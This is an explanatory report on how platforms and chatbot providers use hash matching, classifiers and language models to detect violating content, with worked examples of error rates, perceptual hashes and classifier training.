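# Automated Content Review: How Machine Learning Detects Violating Content and Where It Fails

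## What content review is and where machines enter it

Content review is the work of deciding whether an item violates a company's written policy, including its definitions and exceptions, and what to do about it. The item may be a post, an image, a video, an account, or a message to a chatbot and the chatbot's answer. Many writers call content review "content moderation." Winder, Marsden and Rotundo (2023), in *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems*, a study for the British regulator Ofcom, describe it as reviewing what users post against a platform's guidelines and taking action when it violates them. The European Union's Digital Services Act (opening articles in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*) defines it more broadly as "detecting, identifying and addressing" content that is illegal or conflicts with the provider's terms, whether or not the work is automated.

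Volume is the main reason for automating content review. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, people upload billions of items a day to Facebook and Instagram, and the company has thousands of reviewers. Reviewing content also harms the people who do it. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for the digital-rights group EFF, York and McSherry (2026) call relief for reviewers the main benefit of automation, but add that the workers who train the models face much the same material.

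Platforms added new review tools to the ones they already had. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the company's review began with users reporting posts and staff removing them one at a time. EFF's history starts with the early automation used elsewhere, which consisted of spam filters and lists of banned words. Then came file fingerprints, short codes computed from a file that let a platform recognise copies of material it has already judged. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, dates YouTube's Content ID, which looks for copyrighted material, to 2007, and PhotoDNA, which looks for known images of child sexual abuse, to 2009. Classifiers can catch new violations, which fingerprints cannot. These models take an item and return a category or a score, usually after training on examples that people have judged. Both Google and Facebook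 announced in 2017 that they were using machine learning against extremist content. In 2020 the pandemic abruptly cut the number of reviewers at work, and platforms relied on automation far more. The latest addition is the large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and can follow written instructions, including a written policy. By January 2025 Meta was using LLMs for a second opinion on some content before it acted.

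### One post, from upload to appeal

Suppose a user in France uploads a photo of a colleague with a mocking caption. In a step called proactive detection, software scans the upload, often before anyone has seen it. It compares the file with fingerprints of known violating content and runs classifiers on the picture and the caption. The file matches no fingerprint and the bullying classifier returns a middling score, so the post goes up.

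The colleague sees the post and reports it. Where Meta's technology can analyse a reported item, Meta lets it act on the report, or take no action, without a person. Bullying is poorly suited to automated review because whether a caption is cruel or affectionate may depend on how two people know each other. Meta's *How review teams work* gives bullying as an example of a case that the company sends to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge. So the post joins a reviewer's queue. Meta tries to put the potentially most harmful items first, so a mild insult may wait.

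The reviewer compares the post with the policy's definition of bullying. Sometimes the company supplies extra information, such as that people targeted by a slur also use the word for themselves. A reviewer who is still unsure can pass the case to specialists.

When a reviewer finds a violation, removal is only one possible consequence. The European Commission's *API and Schema*, which defines the form that platforms fill in for each restriction they impose in the EU, also has entries for demoting a post so that fewer people see it, putting it behind an age limit, restricting interaction with it, and labelling it. A platform can also stop payments to the user, or suspend or close the account. It can combine these measures in one decision. In the Commission's sample record, the platform disabled a video, terminated payments and suspended the account. In serious cases, a company may also inform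 the police.

The platform must then send the user in France a statement of reasons. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the Digital Services Act, this statement gives the type of restriction, the ground for it (the law or the platform's own terms) and the facts the platform relied on. The user can use this information to appeal. The platform then reviews the post again and restores it if it finds that it made a mistake.

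### Counting the errors

The reviewer's verdict also serves as a label, a judgment that someone attaches to an item and that engineers use to train or test a system. Winder and colleagues found that platforms commonly train classifiers on these verdicts and compare the results of live models with human classifications to check that the models still perform well.

A classifier usually outputs a score for how likely or how strong a violation is. The platform picks a threshold, and the system acts on posts that score above it. In an invented example, careful reviewers have labelled ten of 100 posts as violating, and a classifier flags twelve of the 100.

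| | Violating | Not violating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 4 (false positives) | 12 |
| Not flagged | 2 (false negatives) | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of posts in the pool that violate the rules, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Some platforms count views instead of posts, so widely seen posts count for more. A false positive is a flagged post that breaks no rule, and removing it is over-enforcement. A false negative is a violating post that the classifier did not flag. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are violating, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of violating posts that the classifier flagged, here 8 of 10, or 80%.

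Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a higher threshold, the same classifier might flag only seven posts, six of them violating. Precision rises to 86% and recall falls to 60%; the platform wrongly flags one post instead of four but misses four violations instead of two. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced a change of this kind in January 2025, saying that Meta's filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali).

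Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, is a poor guide. The classifier in the table is right about 94 posts in 100, but a system that flagged nothing would be right about 90. Kayyali warns that a company can call a classifier "99% accurate" and mean any of several measures, and some published percentages don't measure accuracy at all. Meta reported in 2023 that, for most types of violation, its technology found more than 90% of the content it acted on before anyone reported it. Suppose the platform in the table removes all twelve flagged posts, and then one of the two it missed, after a user reports it. It has found 12 of the 13 removed posts itself, or 92%, but four of the 13 removals were mistakes and one violating post is still up. A proactive detection rate like this measures how removals began, so readers cannot calculate precision or recall from it.

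Even a well-chosen measure of a classifier's performance is only as reliable as the labels it is calculated from. New America's *The Limitations of Automated Tools in Content Moderation* notes that researchers often define accuracy as agreement with human judgments, which carry people's own biases. Platforms told Winder and colleagues that they had trouble writing policies that define a harm precisely. For some posts, more than one label is defensible. If two trained reviewers would disagree about the mocking caption, a "false positive" may only mean that the classifier's label matched the judgment of the reviewer whose label wasn't used as the correct answer.

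### Finding, deciding and acting

Content review consists of three tasks. Finding means picking out items to check from everything users upload. Deciding means judging an item against the policy. Acting means carrying out the consequence, such as a deletion, a warning screen or a closed account. A machine may do any of these without doing the others, so "AI removed my post" can describe several different arrangements.

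Companies build detection and enforcement as separate parts. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system that determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a review team. Winder and colleagues describe a similar design across the industry, where many systems tag an item with whatever they detect and business rules then send it to review or block it.

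The tasks are easy to confuse because a single score can serve all of them. Kayyali describes hate-speech classifiers that sent a post to a human reviewer at a lower level of confidence and removed it automatically only at a very high one. If the cut-offs were 0.6 and 0.95, the model would find a post that scored 0.7, and a person would decide the case. If the post scored 0.97, the model would in effect both find it and decide the case, and other software would delete it. The model does the same thing each time, and the company chooses how to use the score.

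Other combinations are also common. When a user reports a post and Meta's technology resolves the report, a person finds the post and a machine decides what happens to it. In other cases, a reviewer decides to remove an image, and software then finds and removes its duplicates. Choosing what counts as a duplicate can also require a judgment about content. Meta gives the example of an image with a false headline about public health, a screenshot of that image, and a third version in which two changed words make the headline true. If software treats the third version as a copy, it applies the decision about the false headline to a true one that no reviewer has assessed.

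The EU's form also separates the tasks. One field records whether the platform, a user or a "trusted flagger" (an organisation with official standing to report illegal content) raised the matter. Another records whether detection was automated, and a third records whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated.

Whether a machine assists reviewers or replaces them depends on who makes the final decision. Even sophisticated software that fills or ranks a reviewer's queue, or offers a second opinion, only assists reviewers as long as a person decides. It replaces them when its output takes effect and no person looks at the item unless someone complains. A right of appeal to a person does not turn replacement into assistance, since most of the machine's decisions may never reach that person. A company can do both for different decisions. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with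 AI* (March 2026) describes a gradual move to "AI-first enforcement" but leaves people to make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and to inform the police.

The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, which collects online platforms' statements of reasons for restricting content, held about 3.8 billion statements from 367 active platforms for a period of 180 days, and 43% of them recorded fully automated decisions. That share doesn't measure how far machines have replaced people in deciding disputes over speech, because a single service, Google Shopping, files the large majority of all statements, almost entirely for product listings, as Maynard found in *DSA statements of reasons*. Platforms also owe a statement only when they restrict something, so the database leaves out posts that a classifier scored as harmless and no person checked, even though the machine's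 decision was final for anyone those posts attacked.

### Reviewing a chat

The companies that run chatbots face the same task, with prompts and answers in place of posts, and they use familiar tools. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, lists classifiers, fingerprint matching, blocklists and reasoning models (LLMs that work through a problem before answering). When these systems flag a conversation or an account, trained staff read it in context and judge whether it breaks the policy, needs a closer look or can be dismissed. OpenAI may ban the user, along with the user's other accounts, and it notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Users can appeal.

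Unlike a public post, a chat has no audience. Thousands of strangers may see a post and any of them can report it, while a user who asks a chatbot for help with a crime is unlikely to report the conversation. OpenAI does take reports from users and outsiders, according to its *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*. But for child sexual abuse, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, expert human review occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse. Readers have a fair chance of catching a violation that a classifier misses on a public platform, but one missed in a private chat will probably stay unseen, so recall at the finding stage matters more for chats.

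Unlike a social network, a chatbot provider has a model that writes half of the conversation, so it can intervene before there is anything to remove. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, themselves versions of the company's Claude model, that run during a conversation. Each detects a particular kind of harm. If one detects a probable attempt to write malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply altogether. Anthropic can also issue warnings and close accounts.

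It is also less clear how much text to judge at once. A reviewer can often judge a post by itself. In a chat, as OpenAI notes, a single message may look harmless while a long conversation, or several of them, suggests something worse, and the same question about a weapon may come from a novelist, a frightened reader of the news or someone planning an attack. Anthropic therefore summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which can expose an automated influence campaign whose separate requests all look ordinary. This reduces privacy, because following a pattern means examining more of what a user wrote in confidence. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information and requires them to keep it confidential.

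Outsiders can see less of this work. The EU database takes statements only from services that spread users' content to the public, so it generally excludes action over private chats, and the companies' own totals give little detail. Anthropic reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. It bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported countries, as well as its usage policy, so neither total shows how many people wrote something harmful.

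## Kinds of violating content and how each is detected

A person or a model has to read a message to a chatbot to tell whether it was harmful. Anthropic also bans some accounts for use from unsupported countries, and detecting that may only require checking where the account connects from.

Grouping violations by the evidence that settles a case is more useful for understanding detection than grouping them by the harm they do, as policies mostly do. A file may be a copy of one that people have already judged illegal. An image may show something the policy restricts, such as nudity or gore. In other cases, the violation depends on what a message means, how accounts behave, or whether a statement is false. A single item can involve several of these. For example, a fraudulent advert may combine a stolen photo, a false promise and a network of fake accounts, so a platform that misses the photo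 can still catch the network.

### Known files

Hash matching, which compares file fingerprints, or hashes, is the usual way to detect child sexual abuse material and terrorist propaganda already in circulation. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) distinguishes two ways of computing a hash. Cryptographic hashing identifies exact copies. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so false matches are practically impossible, but resizing or re-saving a picture is enough to escape detection. Perceptual hashing gives similar-looking pictures the same or similar hashes, so a compressed or slightly altered copy can still match.

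Most perceptual hash functions follow similar steps, as Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. The software standardises the picture, usually by shrinking it to a fixed size and sometimes by removing the colour. It measures features such as the brightness of each region and turns the measurements into a string of bits. Then it compares that string with the strings on a list.

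Suppose a simplified version of the software shrinks a listed photo to eight squares with brightness 200, 180, 60, 40, 190, 90, 50 and 120. The median is 105. Writing 1 for each square above the median and 0 for each square below it gives the hash 11001001. If someone brightens the whole photo by 20, the median also rises by 20 and the hash stays the same. If someone puts a pale logo over the sixth square, raising it from 90 to 130, the median becomes 125, so the sixth bit changes to 1 and the eighth to 0. The Hamming distance between the two hashes, which is the number of positions at which they differ, is 2.

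| Uploaded picture | Hash | Distance from the listed photo |
|---|---|---|
| Brightened copy | 11001001 | 0 |
| Copy with a logo | 11001100 | 2 |
| Cropped copy | 10011010 | 4 |
| Innocent photo with a similar layout | 11010010 | 4 |
| Unrelated photo | 01100110 | 6 |

The platform must choose a match threshold, the largest distance that still counts as a match. At a threshold of 2, the software catches the brightened copy and the one with the logo but misses the cropped copy. At 4, it catches all three but also flags the innocent photo. No threshold separates the cropped copy from the innocent photo, even though their hashes differ from the listed hash in different places. McKeown (2025) points out that Hamming distance doesn't record where hashes differ, and investigates whether edits such as cropping leave patterns in the hash that a better comparison could use.

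Real hashes are much longer. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) introduced PDQ, a free hash function for photos, along with a companion for video. PDQ measures the strength of 256 coarse light-and-dark patterns in a picture and sets one bit for each, depending on whether its strength is above the median. Two random pictures differ in about 128 bits on average, and PDQ's designers regard a difference of 30 bits or fewer as a confident match. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed, produces 1,152 bits and measures the difference between hashes in another way. Microsoft has never published the exact algorithm.

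The rate at which PhotoDNA wrongly matches different pictures is disputed. In 2023, the European Commission told the European Parliament and Council that false positives were no more frequent than 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced that estimate to a 2019 report by Farid that does not explain how he reached it. They ran leaked PhotoDNA code on about 198,000 distinct photos of celebrities' faces. At a threshold of 150, they found one false match in almost 20 billion pairs, which looks close to the official figure. Because a platform compares each upload with every hash on its list, the risk per upload is higher. Their estimates imply that a face photo checked against 10 million others would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match at that threshold, and about 1 in 60 at a threshold of 175. PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash, the other function they tested, also missed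 more than 20% of true copies.

These rates may overstate the problem in practice, because celebrity portraits resemble one another and the researchers had no access to real abuse imagery. The rates are still high enough that a company should have a person check a match before it reports anyone. False matches have already had severe consequences for innocent people.

Perceptual hashing can also match similar pictures of different objects because, as Ofcom notes, it compares the images and not what they depict. Even a correct match shows only that two files are copies. That is enough to establish a violation for child sexual abuse material, which is unacceptable whatever the caption, but not for terrorist propaganda, because a news programme may show the same clip as a terrorist group.

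### Shared lists

The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives reports of suspected child exploitation from companies and the public, and shares a list of hashes of confirmed material. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 12.1 million hashes on the list, which 78 companies had chosen to use by the end of 2025. Analysts review a file at least three times before they add its hash. NCMEC also runs Take It Down, a service for people who fear that explicit images of them from before they turned 18 are online. NCMEC passes hashes of the files they report to participating platforms. In 2025, people asked the service for help with more than 273,000 images and videos.

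Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* found similar databases for terrorist content and for intimate images shared without consent, but none for fraudulent adverts or pictures promoting illegal drugs. It also lists the need to trust a database's integrity as a limitation of the method. A platform cannot easily check an entry, because a hash does not show the original picture, and one wrong entry can cause the same mistake at every company that uses the database.

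### New abuse imagery

Lists of known images don't include newly taken photographs. A new photograph of a child whom investigators already know won't match older photographs of that child unless the images are nearly the same.

Hash matching is still valuable because many of the same files are sent repeatedly. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 13.9 million were distinct, and 26.3 million videos, of which 7.3 million were distinct. Imagery of one child has appeared in NCMEC's reports more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. These figures do not show what share of material matching would miss, because a distinct file may have been seen before.

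Generative AI produces abuse imagery that has no earlier copy. In 2025 NCMEC received more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing such imagery, making it or trying to make it. In total, it received 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI. More than 1.1 million of these came from Amazon and concerned suspected abuse images in training data, with no usable information about offenders or victims. NCMEC also received 1.4 million reports of adults enticing children online, where the evidence may be a conversation with no image to match. That was 158% more than in 2024, partly because a US law now requires companies to report enticement.

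Classifiers can find abuse images that aren't on any list of known images, because they score a new picture by the features it shares with labelled examples. A high score is weaker evidence than a close match to a listed image. False alarms are typically innocent or legal images that resemble illegal ones, such as a family's beach photos or legal pornography with young-looking adults, because people's ages are hard to judge from a picture.

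Bluesky, a social network with 41 million users at the end of 2025, combines the methods. It matches hashes and uses Safer, a tool from the child-protection organisation Thorn that provides hash databases and other detection tools. According to Bluesky (2026), automated systems flagged 12,647 items in 2025 and removed them from public view before specialists reviewed them. The company then sent NCMEC 5,238 reports. Readers can't calculate an error rate from these totals because one report may cover several files. The totals also don't separate items found by classifiers from hash matches.

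Once specialists confirm a new image, they can add its hash to a list that software uses to look for later copies. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 14.6 million files in 2025. Its systems recognise those files when companies report them again, so staff have more time for newer imagery and for children who may still be in danger.

### What a picture shows

Nudity, sexual activity and gore are often recognizable from a single image, and the usual detector is an image classifier. Bluesky sends every uploaded image and video to Hive, a company that sells such classifiers. According to Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Hive returns 128 scores, each for a visual category such as sexual activity, heavy bleeding or a corpse, and Bluesky's own software turns the scores into labels by fixed rules. A score of at least 0.90 for sexual activity produces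 the label "porn", and at least 0.96 for self-harm produces "self-harm".

The typical mistake is flagging a harmless picture because it looks like a harmful one. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) examined posts that Bluesky had labelled but that they judged harmless. These included body art that imitated self-harm, film stills labelled as graphic, and pop album covers labelled as sexual. New America described an older form of the problem, in which software recognises a breast but cannot tell pornography from breastfeeding.

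Harmful images can go unlabelled because of the company's rules as well as the model. Singh and colleagues took 336 labelled images and found the most similar unlabelled post for each. They then applied Bluesky's published rules to the Hive classifier's scores for the unlabelled posts, which flagged 47. Annotators judged 36 of the rest harmful. For 22 of these, a relevant score fell short of its threshold. For the other 14, Hive had given a high score to a category that no rule uses, such as cleavage, which it scored as almost certain in seven images. Whether the missing labels on those 14 are mistakes depends on what Bluesky wants its policy to cover. The published rules date from 2024, so the live ones may differ.

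### What words mean

Whether a message counts as hate, a threat, harassment or encouragement of self-harm depends on what it means. Platforms usually look for such messages with text classifiers or language models, along with user reports. These systems typically make mistakes when a message's wording doesn't match its meaning. A system may flag a woman's post quoting a threat she received, but miss an insult made of ordinary words. New America gives the example of white supremacists who used company names such as "Google" and "Yahoo" in place of ethnic slurs.

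People find these cases hard too. Bluesky explains that to tell a threat from an exaggeration, a moderator may need to know the relationship between the people involved and whether the threat is credible. Majumdar and colleagues had two annotators label 4,000 Bluesky posts under rules they had worked out together in a pilot. The annotators disagreed mostly about rudeness, intolerance and threats. Such labels provide no firm standard for training or testing a detector, whereas two people comparing a file with its listed copy will nearly always agree on whether they match.

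### How accounts behave

Spam, scams and impersonation may be hard to recognise from a single post. An invitation to see holiday photos is harmless between friends, but it is spam if 500 new accounts send it in the same minute. Majumdar and colleagues left spam out of their benchmark because it reflects an account's behaviour more than the content of individual posts.

Detectors usually combine signals about accounts, such as their age, connections and posting times, in hand-written rules or a trained model. Meta (2026) describes an account takeover that its AI system detected from a login in a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which would have looked harmless to a reviewer on its own. The system also identified a fake shop from a real company's logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. Meta reports that in early tests such systems stopped 5,000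 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.

Behaviour is also the main evidence against covert political campaigns. Bluesky removed 3,619 accounts in 2025 for suspected influence operations, relying mainly on signs of coordination and technical indicators. Individual posts in such a campaign may be lawful opinions that break no content rule.

False alarms typically come from people who behave unusually for innocent reasons. A traveller who logs in abroad, changes a password and updates a profile produces the same signals as someone who has stolen the account. Volunteers who all post the same appeal at noon can look like a network of bots. The detector is likely to miss operators who run only a few accounts, use them slowly and make them seem unconnected. Some operators reach Bluesky from accounts on other services, through software that copies posts across, and Bluesky says this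 makes them harder to detect and trace.

### Whether a claim is true

The post "polls close at eight" may be true in one town and false in the next, so its text alone doesn't show whether it is misinformation. Majumdar and colleagues list outside sources for fact-checking among the context that the models in their tests lacked.

People commonly establish that a claim is false, and software then finds posts that repeat it, using hashes for copied images and language models for reworded text. The typical mistake is to treat similar wording as the same claim. In Meta's example, changing two words made a false headline true. A new false claim spreads freely until somebody checks it. Models that can search for sources shorten that delay, but a breaking story may not have a reliable source yet.

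A post often has to be more than false to violate a policy. Bluesky's guidelines forbid false information that is likely to cause immediate real-world harm, as well as interference with democratic processes such as voting. A reviewer who finds that a health claim is false must still estimate what readers will do if they believe it.

### Bluesky as a test

If the kind of evidence largely determines the detector, we would expect a platform to automate the labels it can settle from a picture or an account's behaviour and have people apply those that depend on meaning. Outsiders can check this on Bluesky, which publishes its labels as a public stream. Software applied 95% of Bluesky's labels in 2025. The table combines the company's figures for manual labelling with the audit by Singh and colleagues, who measured the time between a post and its label and judged about 111 posts for each harm label.

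| Label | Applied by hand | Median delay | Labelled posts that auditors judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | 1% | 5.5 seconds | 100% |
| Sexual | 3% | 6.2 seconds | 86% |
| Nudity | 18% | 8.1 seconds | 94% |
| Graphic media | 3% | 4.9 seconds | 80% |
| Self-harm | 8% | 10.2 seconds | 92% |
| Spam | 1% | 1.7 seconds | not assessed |
| Threat | 100% | 10.8 days | 89% |
| Intolerant | 100% | 13.0 days | 67% |
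| Rude | 100% | 8.4 days | 51% |

The division is close to the expected one. The delays exaggerate how slowly people work, since they include the time before anyone reported the post. The low figure for rudeness may also overstate moderators' errors, because nearly all the posts labelled rude were replies, and the auditors read them without the conversation, which Bluesky's moderators may have seen.

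Bluesky has automated only the visible part of its self-harm category. The category covers "glorifying discussions", which have to be understood, as well as graphic images, but Hive examines only images and can't detect a text-only post that encourages self-harm. For sexual art, software finds the nudity in seconds, but the label for figurative sexual art arrives after a median of 10.8 days. This is because, according to Bluesky's report for 2024, moderators mostly applied it when artists appealed against a label meant for real photographs.

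Bluesky also automates some judgments about meaning when the consequence is mild. In October 2025 it began testing software that identifies toxic or bad-faith replies and places them behind an extra click. Bluesky says daily reports of antisocial behaviour then fell by about 79%. Readers can still open a reply that the software has misjudged, so a mistake harms the reply's author less than removing it would. The fall in reports does not show how often the software was right, because people are less likely to report replies they do not see.

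Leaving judgments about meaning to people lowers recall. Singh and colleagues judged 27 of 1,000 random posts harmful. Bluesky had labelled six of the ten that belonged under its automated labels and none of the other 17. Moderators mostly see what users report, so a hateful post that nobody reports usually stays unlabelled. The numbers are small, but the gap is large enough to explain the interest in using language models for this work. In tests by Majumdar and colleagues, such models found many more of the harmful posts than Bluesky's system did.

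### The hazard list for chatbots

Chatbot companies work with different categories. A widely supported list comes from MLCommons, an association of university and industry members that develops AI benchmarks. Its AILuminate benchmark tests whether a chatbot gives harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines twelve hazards, and MLCommons still uses twelve categories. The table lists them beside Bluesky's sixteen policies.

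| Hazard | What makes a chatbot's answer violating | Nearest Bluesky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | Enables, encourages or endorses violence against people or animals | Public safety; animal safety |
| Sex-related crimes | Does the same for trafficking, assault, harassment or sharing intimate images without consent | Adult content |
| Child sexual exploitation | Contains, describes, enables, encourages or endorses sexual abuse of under-18s | Child safety |
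| Suicide and self-harm | Enables, encourages or endorses intentional self-harm, including disordered eating | Mental health |
| Indiscriminate weapons | Enables, encourages or endorses making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or high-yield explosive weapons | Public safety |
| Nonviolent crimes | Enables, encourages or endorses crimes such as fraud, theft, drug offences or hacking | Regulated goods; trust and transparency |
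| Hate | Demeans people for sensitive personal characteristics | Anti-discrimination |
| Privacy | Contains non-public personal information that could endanger someone's security | Privacy protection |
| Intellectual property | May infringe someone's rights | Intellectual property |
| Defamation | Is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation | None |
| Specialized advice | Gives medical, legal, financial or electoral advice without a disclaimer, or calls a dangerous activity safe | None |
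| Sexual content | Contains pornography or erotic chat | Adult content (allowed with a label) |

MLCommons classes the first five hazards as physical and the next five as nonphysical. It calls the last two contextual because a provider can leave them out where they do not apply. For example, erotic chat may be the purpose of one product but unacceptable in a product for children.

For most of the twelve categories, whether an answer violates the rules depends on its meaning. An answer may describe a bank robbery, or include a story in which a character urges an accomplice to commit one, but it may not encourage the user to do so. The benchmark is used to assess one text answer at a time, so it has no counterpart to Bluesky's rules on fake accounts and ban evasion. Chatbot providers have to look for such conduct separately, as Anthropic does when it analyses summaries of many conversations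 together.

Annotators also mostly don't have to judge whether a statement is true. For medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, they check only whether the answer contains a disclaimer. This makes the label easier to apply consistently, but it means they pass an answer that gives the wrong dose with a warning and fail one that gives the correct dose without it. Defamation is the main exception, since annotators must establish that the statement is false.

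Applying the list also means judging how much an answer adds to what the user could easily have found elsewhere, which reviewers of ordinary posts seldom have to do. Ghosh and colleagues allow generic information that is too indirect to act on, unless the user shows malicious intent. They prohibit an answer that assembles available facts into a plan for a crime, even if the user shows no such intent. A detector that checks each sentence for forbidden facts could miss such a plan, because each fact may be allowed on its own.

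## Classifiers trained on labelled examples

Platforms have mostly relied on supervised classifiers to review posts and pictures that match no known file. Engineers train these classifiers on examples that people have labelled. The policy affects a classifier only through the labels people chose when applying it, because the text of the policy is not used in training.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built such a classifier for text. OpenAI has since replaced that model but still refers developers to the paper for how the company collects and labels data.

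### From policy to labels

Engineers first need rules precise enough for different annotators to reach the same answer. Markov and colleagues divided their broad categories into levels. Hate had two violating levels, one for threats or calls for violence and one for derogatory stereotypes or support for hateful statements. Two harmless levels covered neutral mentions of a group and hate speech quoted in order to comment on it, so annotators knew how to label text that only resembled a violation. The team met regularly to review borderline texts and disagreements between outside annotators and OpenAI's own auditors, then added examples and clearer definitions to the instructions.

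Some disagreement among raters always remains. A company can take the majority verdict, ask an expert or record the split. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the widely used classifier Perspective API, recorded the split. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains that a comment that six of ten raters called toxic received the label 0.6. A majority vote would have given it the same label as a comment that all ten called toxic.

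Labels also contain plain mistakes. A simple agreement rate hides them, just as accuracy hides a classifier's misses. OpenAI's auditors instead checked, for each category, ten texts that annotators had labelled as violating and ten that the model scored above 50%. The team also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. Auditors then checked some of the texts where the model and the label disagreed. If more than 30% of those labels were wrong, annotators relabelled every disputed text.

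A company building a classifier for child sexual abuse material may not be allowed to hold the training examples. Winder and colleagues found that firms in this field often train "blind", which means they send the training job to an authorised body, such as a police force, and never see the images.

### Finding enough violations

Of the user prompts OpenAI sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. At the second rate, annotators would have to read, on average, almost 6,000 random prompts to find one threat and nearly six million to collect a thousand.

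Markov and colleagues first had the language model GPT-3 write examples from templates that specified details such as the narrator, the type of text and when an act of self-harm took place. They then used active learning, in which the current model's scores help determine what people label next. In each round, the model scored a large random sample of real traffic, and the team selected texts with high scores, which were probably violations, and texts with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain and a label would improve it most. They also selected some texts at random to keep part of the training data representative.

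The team compared active learning with random selection. Both versions started with 6,000 public examples and added about 2,000 texts from a pool of 500,000 in each of three rounds. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning violated at least one category, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. The last two columns show the results of applying the measured rates to a batch of 2,000.

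| Category | Random selection | Active learning | Violations in 2,000 random texts | Violations in 2,000 chosen texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 30 | 511 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 10 | 198 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 2 | 37 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 1 | 13 |

The classifier trained on the chosen texts also improved more in every category. However, active learning misses a new kind of violation if the model gives it a score near zero, so only the random selection can bring it to an annotator.

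Public datasets are a poor substitute for a company's own traffic as training data. Markov and colleagues measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly a classifier's average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the proportion of content that is violating. A model trained on about 90,000 public examples scored only 0.063 for detecting self-harm content in OpenAI's traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled examples from OpenAI's traffic raised it to 0.621.

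### From a sentence to a score

A classifier calculates with numbers, so software must first turn each item into a list of them. The simplest method for text uses one number per word in a vocabulary, 1 if the word appears and 0 if it doesn't. A logistic classifier then computes

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here n is the number of words in the vocabulary, xᵢ is the 1 or 0 for word i, and wᵢ is that word's weight, which is positive if the word makes a violation more likely. The bias b is the starting value before any weights are added. The total, z, can be any number. The second formula, in which e is about 2.718, converts z to a score p between 0 and 1.

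A toy classifier for insults might have a bias of −3 and weights of 0.8 for "you", 3.6 for "idiot", −1.5 for "thanks" and 0 for everything else. For "You are an idiot", z = −3 + 0.8 + 3.6 = 1.4, and p = 1 / (1 + 0.247) = 0.802. "You are no idiot" gets the same score, because "no" has a weight of 0 and the method ignores word order.

Modern classifiers avoid this by using a neural network, which turns the text into a list of numbers that depends on the order of the words and on their neighbours. The last step is still much like the one above. In OpenAI's 2022 model, a small GPT model produced the numbers and eight "heads" converted them into eight scores, so a text could score highly for both hate and violence. The later version of Perspective works from characters instead of whole words. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) found that it beat strong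 alternatives in tests that included disguised spellings and hateful emoji. An image is already stored as numbers, which give the brightness of each pixel in three colours, and a network reduces them to a shorter list in a similar way.

### Learning the weights

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the scores are from the labels. For one example, the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

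L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The label y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, p is the score, and ln is the natural logarithm. If annotators labelled "You are an idiot" as a violation, the loss is −ln 0.802 = 0.22. If they labelled it as harmless, perhaps because friends were joking, the loss is −ln 0.198 = 1.62. More confident mistakes produce larger losses, so a score of 0.99 for a text labelled harmless gives a loss of 4.6.

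After each example, or more often after a batch, the software changes every weight by −η(p − y)xᵢ, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. It changes the bias in the same way, with 1 in place of xᵢ. With η = 0.5 and the comment labelled harmless, the bias and the weights for "you" and "idiot" each fall by 0.401. The sentence now scores 0.55, as does "You are no idiot". Every other comment with either word also gets a lower score, so one wrong label can affect many posts.

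The formula also works when raters disagree. If 60% of them object to an item, the label is 0.6 and the loss is lowest when p is 0.6, so a model trained on such labels learns to predict the share of raters who would object.

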